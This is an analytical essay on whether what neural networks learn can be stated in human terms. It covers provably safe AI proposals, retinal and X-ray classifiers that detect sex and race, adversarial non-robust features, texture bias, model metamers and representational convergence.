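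A threefold reduction is small, and these networks are tiny. The method also needs the right answer for every input in the set, which is easy to define for finding the largest number in a list but not for identifying pedestrians in photographs.

### Moving learned knowledge into verified code

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using this kind of research to make powerful AI safe. They argue that neural networks are valuable mainly because of how they learn. Training can improve a network in small steps, whereas a search through all possible Python programs has no similar way to move toward a better one. Once training has found a good algorithm, they see no need to keep running it as a neural network, and they expect ordinary software to perform just as well.

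In their plan, AI systems would discover useful algorithms, and interpretability tools or the systems themselves would rewrite these as code. People would write the specification with help from AI, and an AI would search for a proof that the code meets it. Nobody would have to trust that AI, because checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard. They cite a proof checker written in only 300 lines of Python. Secure hardware would run only code that has a valid proof.

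The claim that software would perform just as well is the least supported part of this argument. A network's weights and operations already form a program, so some equivalent program always exists. But the plan needs a program simple enough to verify, and efficient learning doesn't guarantee that what is learned is simple. MIPS failed to recover an algorithm from nearly half of its networks, although these were small, perfectly accurate and trained on simple tasks.

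Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. This is correct in principle for a machine with finitely many states, because one could check every state, but the proof may be far too long to write down. Even at 28 × 28 pixels, there are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images, so a property could hold for all of them without anyone being able to prove it. This is why Gross and colleagues focus on the length of proofs.

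In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson objected that a proof about the physical world covers only a simplified model of it, and that the most worrying threats are too complex to model well. Tegmark and Omohundro propose starting with clearer targets, such as proving that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. But their wider plan includes drones and DNA synthesis machines, where a proof would depend on sensors and on a definition of harm.

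The successes so far don't test the hardest part of the plan, which is finding an exact definition where none is known. Binary addition, the largest number in a list and the sum of the last five numbers all had short, exact definitions before anyone trained a network. Researchers used those definitions to generate the training data and to check the extracted program or the proof. Where there was no such definition, as with the photographs and the attention heads, they got approximate descriptions that still depended on learned parts.

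A defender of the plan could reply that researchers have to start with known answers, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether an extraction method works. MIPS received only examples of addition and still recovered the algorithm, so the same procedure might work on a task that nobody has defined. This is a good reply for extraction. A short definition doesn't guarantee that MIPS will succeed, since it failed on tasks as simple as finding remainders after division by 4, but success may not require one either.

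The reply doesn't help as much with verification. Michaud and colleagues could prove their program correct because "the sum of two numbers" has a meaning that doesn't depend on the program. If a future tool turned a pedestrian detector into readable code, engineers might be able to prove that the code always gives the same answer as the network. They could also prove that it meets partial requirements, such as braking for any nearby obstacle. But proving that the code recognises pedestrians would raise the grounding problem again.

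## What happened when researchers tried to state what a medical image classifier sees?

Some medical image classifiers detect properties that specialists can't see in the image. People can usually tell when a description of a pedestrian detector is wrong, because they can recognise pedestrians themselves, but with these classifiers researchers have to discover what distinguishes the images before they can describe it. They have tried to do this for a patient's sex in photographs of the retina and race in X-rays.

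### Sex in photographs of the retina

A retinal photograph shows the back of the eye. Its main landmarks are the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye; the blood vessels that branch out from the disc; and the fovea, a small pit that gives the sharpest vision. The area around the fovea is called the macula. Ophthalmologists routinely study such photographs but could not tell men's eyes from women's.

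In 2018, Poplin and colleagues trained a network on about 1.8 million retinal photographs, mainly to predict risk factors for heart disease. It also predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97, meaning it would rate a random man's eye as more male than a random woman's 97% of the time. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.93 with about a tenth as many photographs, though their network's accuracy, a different measure, was lower at 86.5%.

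Accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from a London eye hospital, which used a different camera and had many patients with eye disease. The network was right for 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea and 85.4% of the others, so disease accounts for most of the drop. Korot and colleagues infer that the network uses the fovea. This is plausible, but eyes with a damaged fovea may also differ from healthy eyes in other places. The network was also right for 77.0% of 714 photographs that specialists had rejected because the disc, vessels or macula were not clear enough, so much of what it relies on is still present in them.

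### Testing guesses about the difference

Poplin and colleagues' attention maps, also called saliency maps, highlighted the optic disc in 78% of photographs and the vessels in 71%, but they didn't show how the disc or vessels differ between the sexes. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues list some of ophthalmologists' guesses, including the distance from the disc to the fovea, the geometry of the vessels and traces of mascara. They trained their own network, which was 82.9% accurate, and used it to test several ideas.

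One idea was that the network recognised women by a patchwork in the retina. Women usually have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off at random, which might leave such a patchwork. To separate the patchwork from female sex, which would normally occur together, Dieck and colleagues collected photographs from 36 people with Turner syndrome, who have only one X chromosome and so no patchwork. If the network relied on the patchwork, it should not have classified them as female, but it did so for 33 of the 36.

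To find new candidates, the researchers covered small parts of each photograph with a grey square and recorded how the network's score changed. The areas with the strongest effects included the area around the optic disc in 80% of 120 photographs and the centre of the macula in about half. The researchers then marked the disc and fovea in 15,000 photographs, but their sizes and positions overlapped too much between men and women to tell the sexes apart. Finally, they looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores and noticed that the angles between the main vessels differed between men and women. Measurements confirmed the correlation.

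Dieck and colleagues tested this finding with an online quiz. A tutorial explained how to judge the angle between the upper and lower veins on the nose side of the disc, which tends to be narrower in women. The 210 participants practised on 50 photographs with feedback and then classified 50 more without it. They averaged 54% accuracy, significantly better than guessing but far below the network's 82.9%. The angle therefore helps people distinguish the sexes only slightly, at least when they judge it by eye.

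The choice of clue also depended on how the researchers prepared the photographs. They had evened out the colours before training, which made the vessels easier to see but removed most colour differences. The network's answers on raw and processed photographs overlapped only a little, so colour probably carries information about sex as well.

### A rule with 42 measurements

Another group began with measurements instead of a network. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, describe a rule fitted to 1,653 healthy eyes of people aged 40 or over on the Japanese island of Kumejima. The rule uses 42 numbers. They are the average red, green and blue brightness at nine places, the share of red at each of those places, four angles of the main vessels, the angle from the disc to the fovea, and how oval the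 disc is. It combines them as

p = σ(b + Σ βⱼ xⱼ)

This has the same form as a linear probe, but the xⱼ are measurements instead of a layer's activities, and the βⱼ are their fitted weights. Values of p near 0 indicate a typically male eye and values near 1 a typically female one. In the group's studies, women's discs were more oval, their vessels were closer to the fovea, and the background around the disc was greener.

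This is a measurement rule that anyone can apply with a photograph and ordinary image software. Neural networks influenced it slightly. The researchers measured colour at the fovea because attention maps had highlighted that spot. But the rule works only where someone can take the measurements. Yamashita and colleagues had to exclude 555 of 2,208 normal eyes because the edges of the photograph were unclear or they could not identify the fovea. Korot's network still gave mostly correct answers for photographs of similarly poor quality.

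Yamashita and colleagues give the rule's accuracy as 80.4% and compare it with "97% accuracy" for neural networks. The 97% is Poplin's AUC, not an accuracy. The 80.4% may also be an AUC, because the group used the AUC to measure what it calls accuracy. Its other figures also suggest this. Men averaged 0.35 on the rule's scale and women 0.64, both with a standard deviation of 0.23. If the scores follow bell curves, a random woman would score higher than a random man about 81% of the time, which is what the AUC measures, but the best cut-off would classify only about 74% of eyes correctly.

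Even if both figures are AUCs, they come from different populations, and Poplin's network was trained on over a thousand times as many photographs, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from clues the rule leaves out. Testing the rule and a network on the same photographs would show this.

The group also used the rule to look for links between the score and disease. Women with high blood pressure had an average score of 0.68, compared with 0.63 for other women. But when the researchers analysed sex, age, smoking, blood pressure and diabetes together, only sex was significantly related to the score.

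### Fourteen hypotheses and two tests

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used visualisations only to suggest hypotheses, which they then tested on new photographs. They first trained a network on about 3,300 photographs. It had an AUC of 0.73 on photographs from a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 on a public collection, while a network trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

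They then made saliency maps, which mainly highlighted the disc and vessels. For feature visualisation, they started from real photographs and changed them to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The male versions gained thick tubes that looked like vessels and a sharper disc, while the disc faded in the female versions.

From these pictures, the researchers formed two general ideas: the vessels are more prominent in men, and so is the disc. They turned these ideas into 14 hypotheses about quantities a program can measure. One was that the area around the disc is darker in men. To test it, they defined a ring from the edge of the disc out to 1.4 times the disc's radius and calculated the average brightness of the pixels in the ring, after adjusting for the brightness of the whole photograph.

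They tested all 14 hypotheses on 100 new photographs and reported that nine showed significant differences. They then retested nine on another 400 photographs, correcting for the number of tests, and confirmed five. The effect sizes below are the difference between the male and female averages divided by the standard deviation:

| Difference | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs | Confirmed |
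|---|---|---|---|
| More nodes in the vessel network in men | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Darker ring around the disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel area in the upper quarter on the temple side in men | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Larger disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More vessel area in the lower quarter on the temple side in men | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
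| Larger vessel-free zone at the fovea in women | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| More vessel area overall in men | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

Every effect shrank in the second test, and all but one shrank by more than two thirds. This often happens when researchers select the largest differences from a small sample, because chance has exaggerated some of them. Without the second test, Delavari and colleagues would have reported four differences that did not hold up and greatly overestimated most of the others.

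The confirmed differences are small. The largest is in the number of nodes, where a randomly chosen man's eye would have more than a randomly chosen woman's only about 58% of the time. Two of the five differences were barely statistically significant, with corrected p-values of 0.045 and 0.048 against a threshold of 0.05. The 500 photographs appear to come from only 367 patients, but the researchers used a standard t-test, which treats every photograph as independent and can therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is.

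The vessel measurements depend on another neural network, which marks the vessels in each photograph. Relying on this network is less worrying than relying on the sex classifier, because a person can compare its markings with the photograph and see where they are wrong.

These tests establish that men's and women's eyes differ, but not that the network uses the differences. The ring around the disc could be darker in men even if the network didn't use it. To find out, the researchers could have lightened the ring in photographs of men and checked whether the network's "male" score fell. Dieck's test with Turner syndrome came closer to this because it measured the network's response to unusual inputs, but it only ruled out an explanation. None of these studies tested a positive explanation by changing only the proposed clue.

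### Training ophthalmologists

Delavari and colleagues also tested whether people could learn to use the differences. They showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of retinas side by side, one a man's and one a woman's, and asked them to pick the man's. Before training, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. The training took about 15 minutes, with a short illustrated presentation followed by 50 practice pairs with feedback. Afterwards, they were right 65.9% of the time on 100 pairs without feedback.

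Another 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs improved from 52.0% to 66.2%. The ophthalmologists' years of examining eyes therefore gave them no advantage, much as professional chick sexers did no better than instructed novices on Biederman and Shiffrar's pictures.

The AUC measures how often a classifier can tell which is which when given a random man's eye and a random woman's. The ophthalmologists did the same task, so their 65.9% is roughly comparable with the AUCs of 0.73 for Delavari's network and 0.97 for Poplin's, although the photographs differed. Their score is harder to compare with the 54% in Dieck's quiz, where people judged one photograph at a time. Under standard assumptions, 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs.

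Delavari and colleagues consider people's performance to be on a par with the network's, and say this fits the idea that people adopted all the knowledge the researchers had drawn from the network. But people and the network could reach similar scores using different clues. The study also can't separate the effect of the written descriptions from that of the practice, because no group received feedback without the descriptions. People may have learned partly from the examples rather than from the five stated differences.

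### A hypothesis about diabetes

If this procedure works for sex, it might also reveal biomarkers, measurable signs of a disease or other bodily condition. A follow-up on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, has so far produced only a hypothesis. For *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) selected 2,967 photographs in which men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, severity of disease and long-term blood sugar, which made it harder for a network to infer sex from those factors. Two networks recognised sex in new photographs with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75.

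Saliency maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that women may be at greater risk of swelling at the macula, and men of the advanced form of the disease in which abnormal vessels grow. They did not test either suggestion on further patients, and they acknowledge that the maps show only where the network found evidence and don't identify any particular kind of damage. An earlier study of sex recognition had already found that the disc provides most of the evidence for men and the macula for women, so the pattern may have little to do with diabetes.

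### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe they can't identify a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from hospitals not used in training, AUCs for racial groups ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans and, less accurately, from mammograms.

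Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category that combines how people identify themselves with how others perceive them. There is thus no obvious anatomical definition for a network to have learned. They still looked for physical properties that might explain the result, and measured how well each predicted race without the image:

| Information used | AUC without the image | AUC of the image network |
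|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index (chest X-rays) | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Diagnosed diseases (chest X-rays) | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Tissue density (mammograms) | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Age and tissue density (mammograms) | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together (chest X-rays) | 0.65 | Above 0.95 |

They also removed information from the chest X-rays. Bones appear bright, so they limited the brightness to hide differences in bone density. The AUC for identifying Black patients remained about 0.95. They also divided each image into nine squares and found that removing any one square made little difference. In most cases, a single square was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image.

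In other experiments, the researchers kept only the coarse shapes or only the fine detail of each image. Networks given only the fine detail still predicted race well, even though the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise the images as X-rays. When the researchers reduced the images to 4 × 4 pixels, the networks still did better than chance. These results make it very unlikely that a description based on one body part would be correct. They also explain why saliency maps didn't help, since no region was consistently important.

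The failed explanations show only that none of the measurements tested is enough by itself. A network could still get more detailed information from the image. Body-mass index is a single number, for example, but an X-ray also shows how tissue is distributed. Gichoya and colleagues say in their abstract that race recognition is not due to proxies such as body-mass index, but later accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

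A network trained on data with equal rates of disease across groups had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.97 for the ordinary network. The researchers don't discuss this drop in the main article. Disease may matter more than the other tests suggest, but balancing the data may also have left fewer images for training.

### How the images were made

A later experiment removed the shapes from the images. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, took about 299,000 chest X-rays and counted how many pixels in each had each shade of grey. Rearranging the pixels at random would leave these counts unchanged. Using only the counts, a set of decision trees predicted race with an AUC of 0.77, and a neural network did so with an AUC of 0.69.

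This result is well above the 0.55 for body-mass index, but still far below the image networks' results. It also doesn't show where the difference comes from. The shades in an X-ray depend on the patient's body, but also on the exposure and how the machine processes the image.

In 2024, Lotter reported that the settings used to take chest X-rays influence how networks recognize a patient's race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes such settings, including the view position, as major contributors. The beam usually passes through a standing patient from back to front, but often passes through a patient in bed from front to back. If one racial group is X-rayed in bed more often, the view becomes a clue to race. Lotter also found that reducing the influence of such settings reduced underdiagnosis bias, in which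 networks miss disease more often in some groups than in others.

Gichoya and colleagues had argued against explanations of this kind because networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital could still predict race. But staff can use different settings on the same machine, so this test doesn't rule those explanations out. If view position is part of the answer, even a complete description of the patients' anatomy would leave out something the network recognises about how hospitals take X-rays.

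*RadDiff* (2026) introduces a system that describes in words how sets of X-rays differ. The researchers applied it to X-rays that a network had confidently classified as coming from White or Asian patients, and found that the two groups differed markedly in how often the X-rays appeared normal. They conclude that non-biological confounders, meaning factors that vary along with race and can stand in for it, largely drive race recognition. Their finding is consistent with Lotter's, but like the retinal tests, it doesn't show that the network uses this difference.

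### Creating a confounder on purpose

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, tested how a confounder can affect race recognition in echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks trained on one standard view at a Los Angeles hospital recognised sex with an AUC of 0.84, but race with AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.60.

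They then built training sets in which race and sex were linked to different degrees. In one, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. In the most extreme, all the White patients were men and all the others were women, so a network could identify race just by recognising sex. They did the same with age, dividing patients at 65. Across the experiments, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. As the imbalance became complete, the AUC for race approached the AUC for recognising sex or age itself.

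A network can therefore appear to recognise race while relying entirely on another property. This shortcut works only if the test data contain a similar imbalance, which is likely when the training and test images come from the same hospital. The groups in real data also differ in many ways. In the Los Angeles data, a list of each patient's other illnesses predicted whether the patient was White about as well as the videos did, with an AUC of 0.62.

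Duffy and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other kinds of image. For chest X-rays, age, sex, disease and body build together had an AUC of only 0.65, so they can't easily account for image networks scoring above 0.95. The X-ray networks must use additional information, whether it comes from the body or from how staff took the picture.

### Removing information about race

Sutariya and Petersen tested whether changing the images before training could reduce the information about race in a disease classifier. They trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays, froze them and trained a probe for race on their activity. They compared whole images with images cropped to a box around the lungs and with images in which they had masked nearly everything outside the lungs. The table shows AUCs on X-rays from another hospital:

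| Images | Race | Disease |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Masked outside the lungs | 0.566 | 0.696 |

Cropping slightly reduced the information about race and barely worsened diagnosis, while masking reduced that information further but made diagnosis worse. On X-rays from the original hospital, neither method changed the probe's results much. The race figures are much lower than Gichoya's because these networks had learned to recognise disease, so the results are of little use for explaining how a network trained to recognise race does it.

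A disease classifier can also contain information about race that has little effect on its diagnoses. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, studied six networks. Linear probes on the networks' activity distinguished Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83. The researchers then removed the part of the activity that a linear model could predict from race, much as in amnesic probing, and retrained classifiers for ten findings such as pneumonia. Their average AUC fell by only 0.0015. Removing information about heart failure lowered it by 0.018, even though probes detected heart failure less well than race.

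The result applies only to information that a linear model can use. A nonlinear probe could still recover race from the altered activity with an AUC of 0.91. The classifiers' AUC also differed between racial groups by an average of 0.069. This gap is many times larger than the effect of removing the linear race signal, so removing that signal would be unlikely to make the diagnoses equally reliable for everyone.

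## What if the network relies on properties people do not perceive?

The networks that recognised race in X-rays could still do so when the images were reduced to fine detail that radiologists could not recognise as an X-ray. Networks that classify everyday photographs may also use properties that people don't perceive, even when anyone can see that the photograph shows a dog. A description of such a network in terms of ears and fur would sound right but leave out some of the properties the network uses.

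### Robust and non-robust features

The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that can make a classifier change its label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the alterations change properties that help to classify images but that people can't see. Researchers had previously treated adversarial examples mostly as a fault in the networks.

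In their definitions, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if, for some ρ above 0,

E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over all images. This means that f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The feature is also robust if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to every image, so that for some γ above 0,

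E[min y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where the minimum is over the allowed changes. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust.

A made-up example shows how a feature can be useful, fragile and invisible. A small colour image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose each number is on average 0.004 above some midpoint in pictures of dogs and 0.004 below it in pictures of cats, but varies independently from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 0.1. Nobody could see such a small difference amid so much variation. But if we add up all 3,072 deviations from the midpoint, the total averages 12.3 for dogs and −12.3 for cats, with a standard deviation of only 5.5. Classifying pictures by the sign of this total is correct about 99% of the time. If an adversary lowers every number by 0.008, about 2 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, a typical dog picture ends up with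 the total of a typical cat picture. The scaled feature's usefulness falls from 0.91 to −0.91.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10, whose photographs fall into ten classes:

1. They trained an ordinary network.
2. They altered each training image until this network assigned it to the next class on the list. The limit on the total change was so strict that, spread evenly, it came to about 2 brightness steps per number.
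3. They gave each altered image its new class as a label, so that pictures of cats now had the label "deer".
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal images with the correct labels.

Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person, yet the network trained on it classified 43.7% of normal images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. If the alterations were meaningless, the network could have learned only wrong pairings, such as calling cats "deer", and would have gotten nearly all normal images wrong. When the researchers chose the wrong class at random for each image, the figure was 63.3%. A network trained on the original images and labels scored 95.3%.

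The new network could also have learned from what people see in the pictures, and would then call a normal cat "deer". It gave such answers for only 16.2% of normal images. The researchers then repeated the experiment with alterations made for a network that they had trained to resist adversarial examples. This time only 5.8% of the new network's answers were correct, and 65.5% were the wrong label that the training data had paired with the visible object. The alterations therefore teach a new network the true classes only if they come from a network that uses fragile features.

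Accuracy was higher on larger photographs of nine kinds of animal, at 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the next class on the list as the label. But the nine groups combine 203 narrower classes, 118 of them dog breeds. If the test images are spread evenly over those classes, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%, so the CIFAR-10 results are better evidence.

A faithful description of the first network has to cover whatever the second one learned from its alterations. Someone who looks at a cat labeled "deer" sees nothing deer-like in it, so the description would contain at least one term that nobody can apply by looking. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such networks can't be both meaningful to people and faithful. Their conclusion is too strong if explanations can include measurement rules. In the example with dogs and cats, the rule "add up the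 deviations and check the sign" is faithful, short and easy to understand, although people would need a computer to apply it. The conclusion is more convincing for explanations that only describe what people see.

Ilyas and colleagues also argue that forcing explanations to look natural hides features the network relies on. Feature visualisation does this when it penalises noise, since a unit may be detecting some of that noise.

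### Objections and replies

Some of the accuracy may come from visible properties. When the wrong label is random, altering a picture towards "frog" could make it slightly more frog-like in ways that people would recognise if the change were larger. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple model on the altered CIFAR-10 images using only features that he could prove were robust. It classified 23.5% of normal images correctly, so visible properties could explain a good part of the 63.3%. In the second version, where the wrong label is always the next class, the same test gave 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that they designed the second version to rule out this problem, and Goh agrees that its result is better supported.

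Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing useful. He searched for alterations that fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task. Alterations made by the usual method gave a newly trained network the same wrong answer 82.5% of the time, while his did so 1.7% of the time. A network trained on his relabelled images classified 2.8% of normal images correctly. The original team accept that adversarial examples can have more than one cause, and claim only that useful non-robust features exist and account for some of them.

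Nakkiran's figures also suggest that the balance between visible and invisible properties depends on how the experiment limits changes to the images. He repeated the original experiment with a limit on the change to each number instead of the total change. The new network classified 23.7% of normal images correctly, but gave 40.4% the wrong label that had been paired with their visible object in training. The correct answers are still well above chance, so the main finding holds up, but the claim that networks prefer the invisible features has weaker support.

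Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the second network copies the first, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the second can't be copying the first one's weights. If it copies the first one's features, that supports their view, because copied features could help on normal images only if they were useful there.

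The formal definition has a flaw that the team partly concede. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that a mixture of an ordinary robust feature and a fragile, uninformative one can meet the definition. The experiments rule out such a mixture as the explanation for their results, because a network that learned from it would have attached the useful part to the wrong label. However, nobody in the exchange had a definition that excludes such mixtures.

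*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to the overlap between features in superposition. An alteration can push several overlapping features slightly and produce a large combined effect. The paper reports about twice as much interference between features in ordinary networks as in robust ones. On this account, people might recognise each feature, and only the overlap would be strange. The two explanations are compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that robust training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack together.

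### Texture and shape

A network can also rely on properties that people see but don't use. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People usually named the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually named the texture. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) describes how training on images with randomised textures made the networks rely more on shape.

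*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found several problems with the test. The added texture often included pieces of the second object's outline, and it filled the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They showed 800 images to a range of networks and to 20 people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second. A standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed out texture, and 83% when they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the shapes of parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. A ResNet50 with modern training kept 62%, and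 ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

However, the comparison is uneven. By the researchers' measures, a 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing left about half of the texture. The network might have done much worse if they had removed the texture as thoroughly. The result is therefore stronger evidence that local shape matters than that texture does not.

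*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) gives another reason to distrust the original scores. Removing the texture from the background of the test images made networks look more shape-biased, although the shapes hadn't changed. So the claim that image networks simply prefer texture was already doubtful in 2025, especially for networks with modern training. These experiments used models released by then, so they don't settle what 2026 models rely on.

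The properties a network relies on also vary with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. Someone who explains a satellite-image classifier in terms of field outlines may therefore be describing how people would do the task rather than how the network does it.

### Images that only the network recognises

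Model metamers are images that cause nearly the same activity in a network but look different to people, the reverse of adversarial examples. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) recorded the activity that a photograph caused in one layer, then adjusted random noise until it caused nearly the same activity, much as in feature visualisation. Every later layer then responds in nearly the same way too, so the network gives the same answer. They kept an image only if its activity matched the original photograph's far more closely than the activities of two random photographs match each other.

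People tried to sort the image metamers into 16 categories. They easily recognised those from early layers, but did little better than guessing on those from the last layers of all ten standard networks. Many of these images looked like noise. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results, with metamers that sounded like noise.

Feather and colleagues tested several explanations for why people find the networks' metamers hard to recognise. Networks trained without labels had the same problem. So did networks trained on images with altered textures, which rules out texture bias as the cause. Training against adversarial examples made the metamers easier to recognise, though still harder than photographs. But among 25 networks trained this way, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

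If a photograph of a stop sign has a metamer that looks like noise, meaning both images produce the same activity in a layer, then the layer doesn't need a visible octagon to produce that activity. The description "red octagon" might still match the network's behavior on every real photograph, as it could if the network relied on the lettering. But a formal specification that covers all possible images would have to accept the noise image too. Engineers could restrict the specification to realistic images, but they would again have to define which images are realistic.

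Metamers that people couldn't recognise were usually hard for other networks to recognise too. Some of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network, so a description of one pedestrian detector may not fit another.

### Do different learners converge?

A more hopeful view is that capable learners end up with similar representations because they learn about the same world. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024, which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even if one learns from images and another from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the suggested endpoint of this convergence as a shared statistical model of reality. The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, extends the idea to people. It holds that a wide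 range of minds would arrive at the same high-level concepts, such as "tree", because these summarise the information that matters from a distance. If this is right, many features of a capable network should match concepts that people already have.

Some features recur across different vision systems. Curve features appear in both InceptionV1 and a vision transformer, and *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) notes that the early visual cortex of many mammals contains similar edge detectors, although later processing differs greatly between species. But researchers can already define edges and curves, so the recurrence of these features is little evidence about whether features for pedestrians recur.

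The broader evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity. One method takes an image, finds the ten images each network represents most similarly to it, and counts the overlap. If six of the ten are the same, the score is 0.6. Another method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of images, so it measures global structure.

Large networks can score highly on similarity partly by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which means 144 comparisons for two 12-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks. To correct for this, they can shuffle the images so that the two networks' representations no longer correspond, then measure the similarity that remains. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction largely removed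 the trend towards greater global similarity in larger networks, but the overlap between neighbours still grew. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the way the correction handles the best match over layers can remove the global trend, so the question remains open.

*Convergence Without Understanding* reports that language models had an average CKA of 0.864 before training and 0.612 after it, so some of the similarity must come from their shared design. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis, though this doesn't refute it, because the hypothesis is about how trained networks change as they become more capable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges there is no consensus on what the networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026)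 adds that agreement between models doesn't establish a single underlying reality, since they may share misleading correlations.

Networks could converge strongly with each other without converging with people. Nakkiran's figure of 82.5% shows that two networks can agree on alterations that people can't see, and Ilyas and colleagues found that such alterations also carry over between networks with different designs. There is some evidence of agreement with people. For example, Colin and colleagues found that features were easier to locate in networks with human-like broad categories, but they studied only six networks.

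### Real patterns or artefacts?

The relabelling experiment shows that the features people can't perceive can't all be noise, because noise wouldn't help on new images. But the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that a useful pattern may still be an artefact, meaning a product of how a system processes its input. For example, a lens flare in a photograph reveals where the light source is, but much of its appearance comes from the lens.

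A pattern can be real even if people can't see it. Many birds have one more type of colour-detecting cell than we do and can see contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us. A biologist who ignored these contrasts could not explain some mating displays.

Buckner suggests three ways to tell the difference. One is to look for the cause of a pattern. Researchers traced the checkerboards in computer-generated images to the step size of one operation and could then reduce them. Another is to check whether the pattern appears with many different methods, since it would then be less likely to come from any one of them. Non-robust features do fairly well on this test because they carry over between network designs. But the networks learned from the same photographs, so all of them could have picked up traces of the cameras or of image compression.

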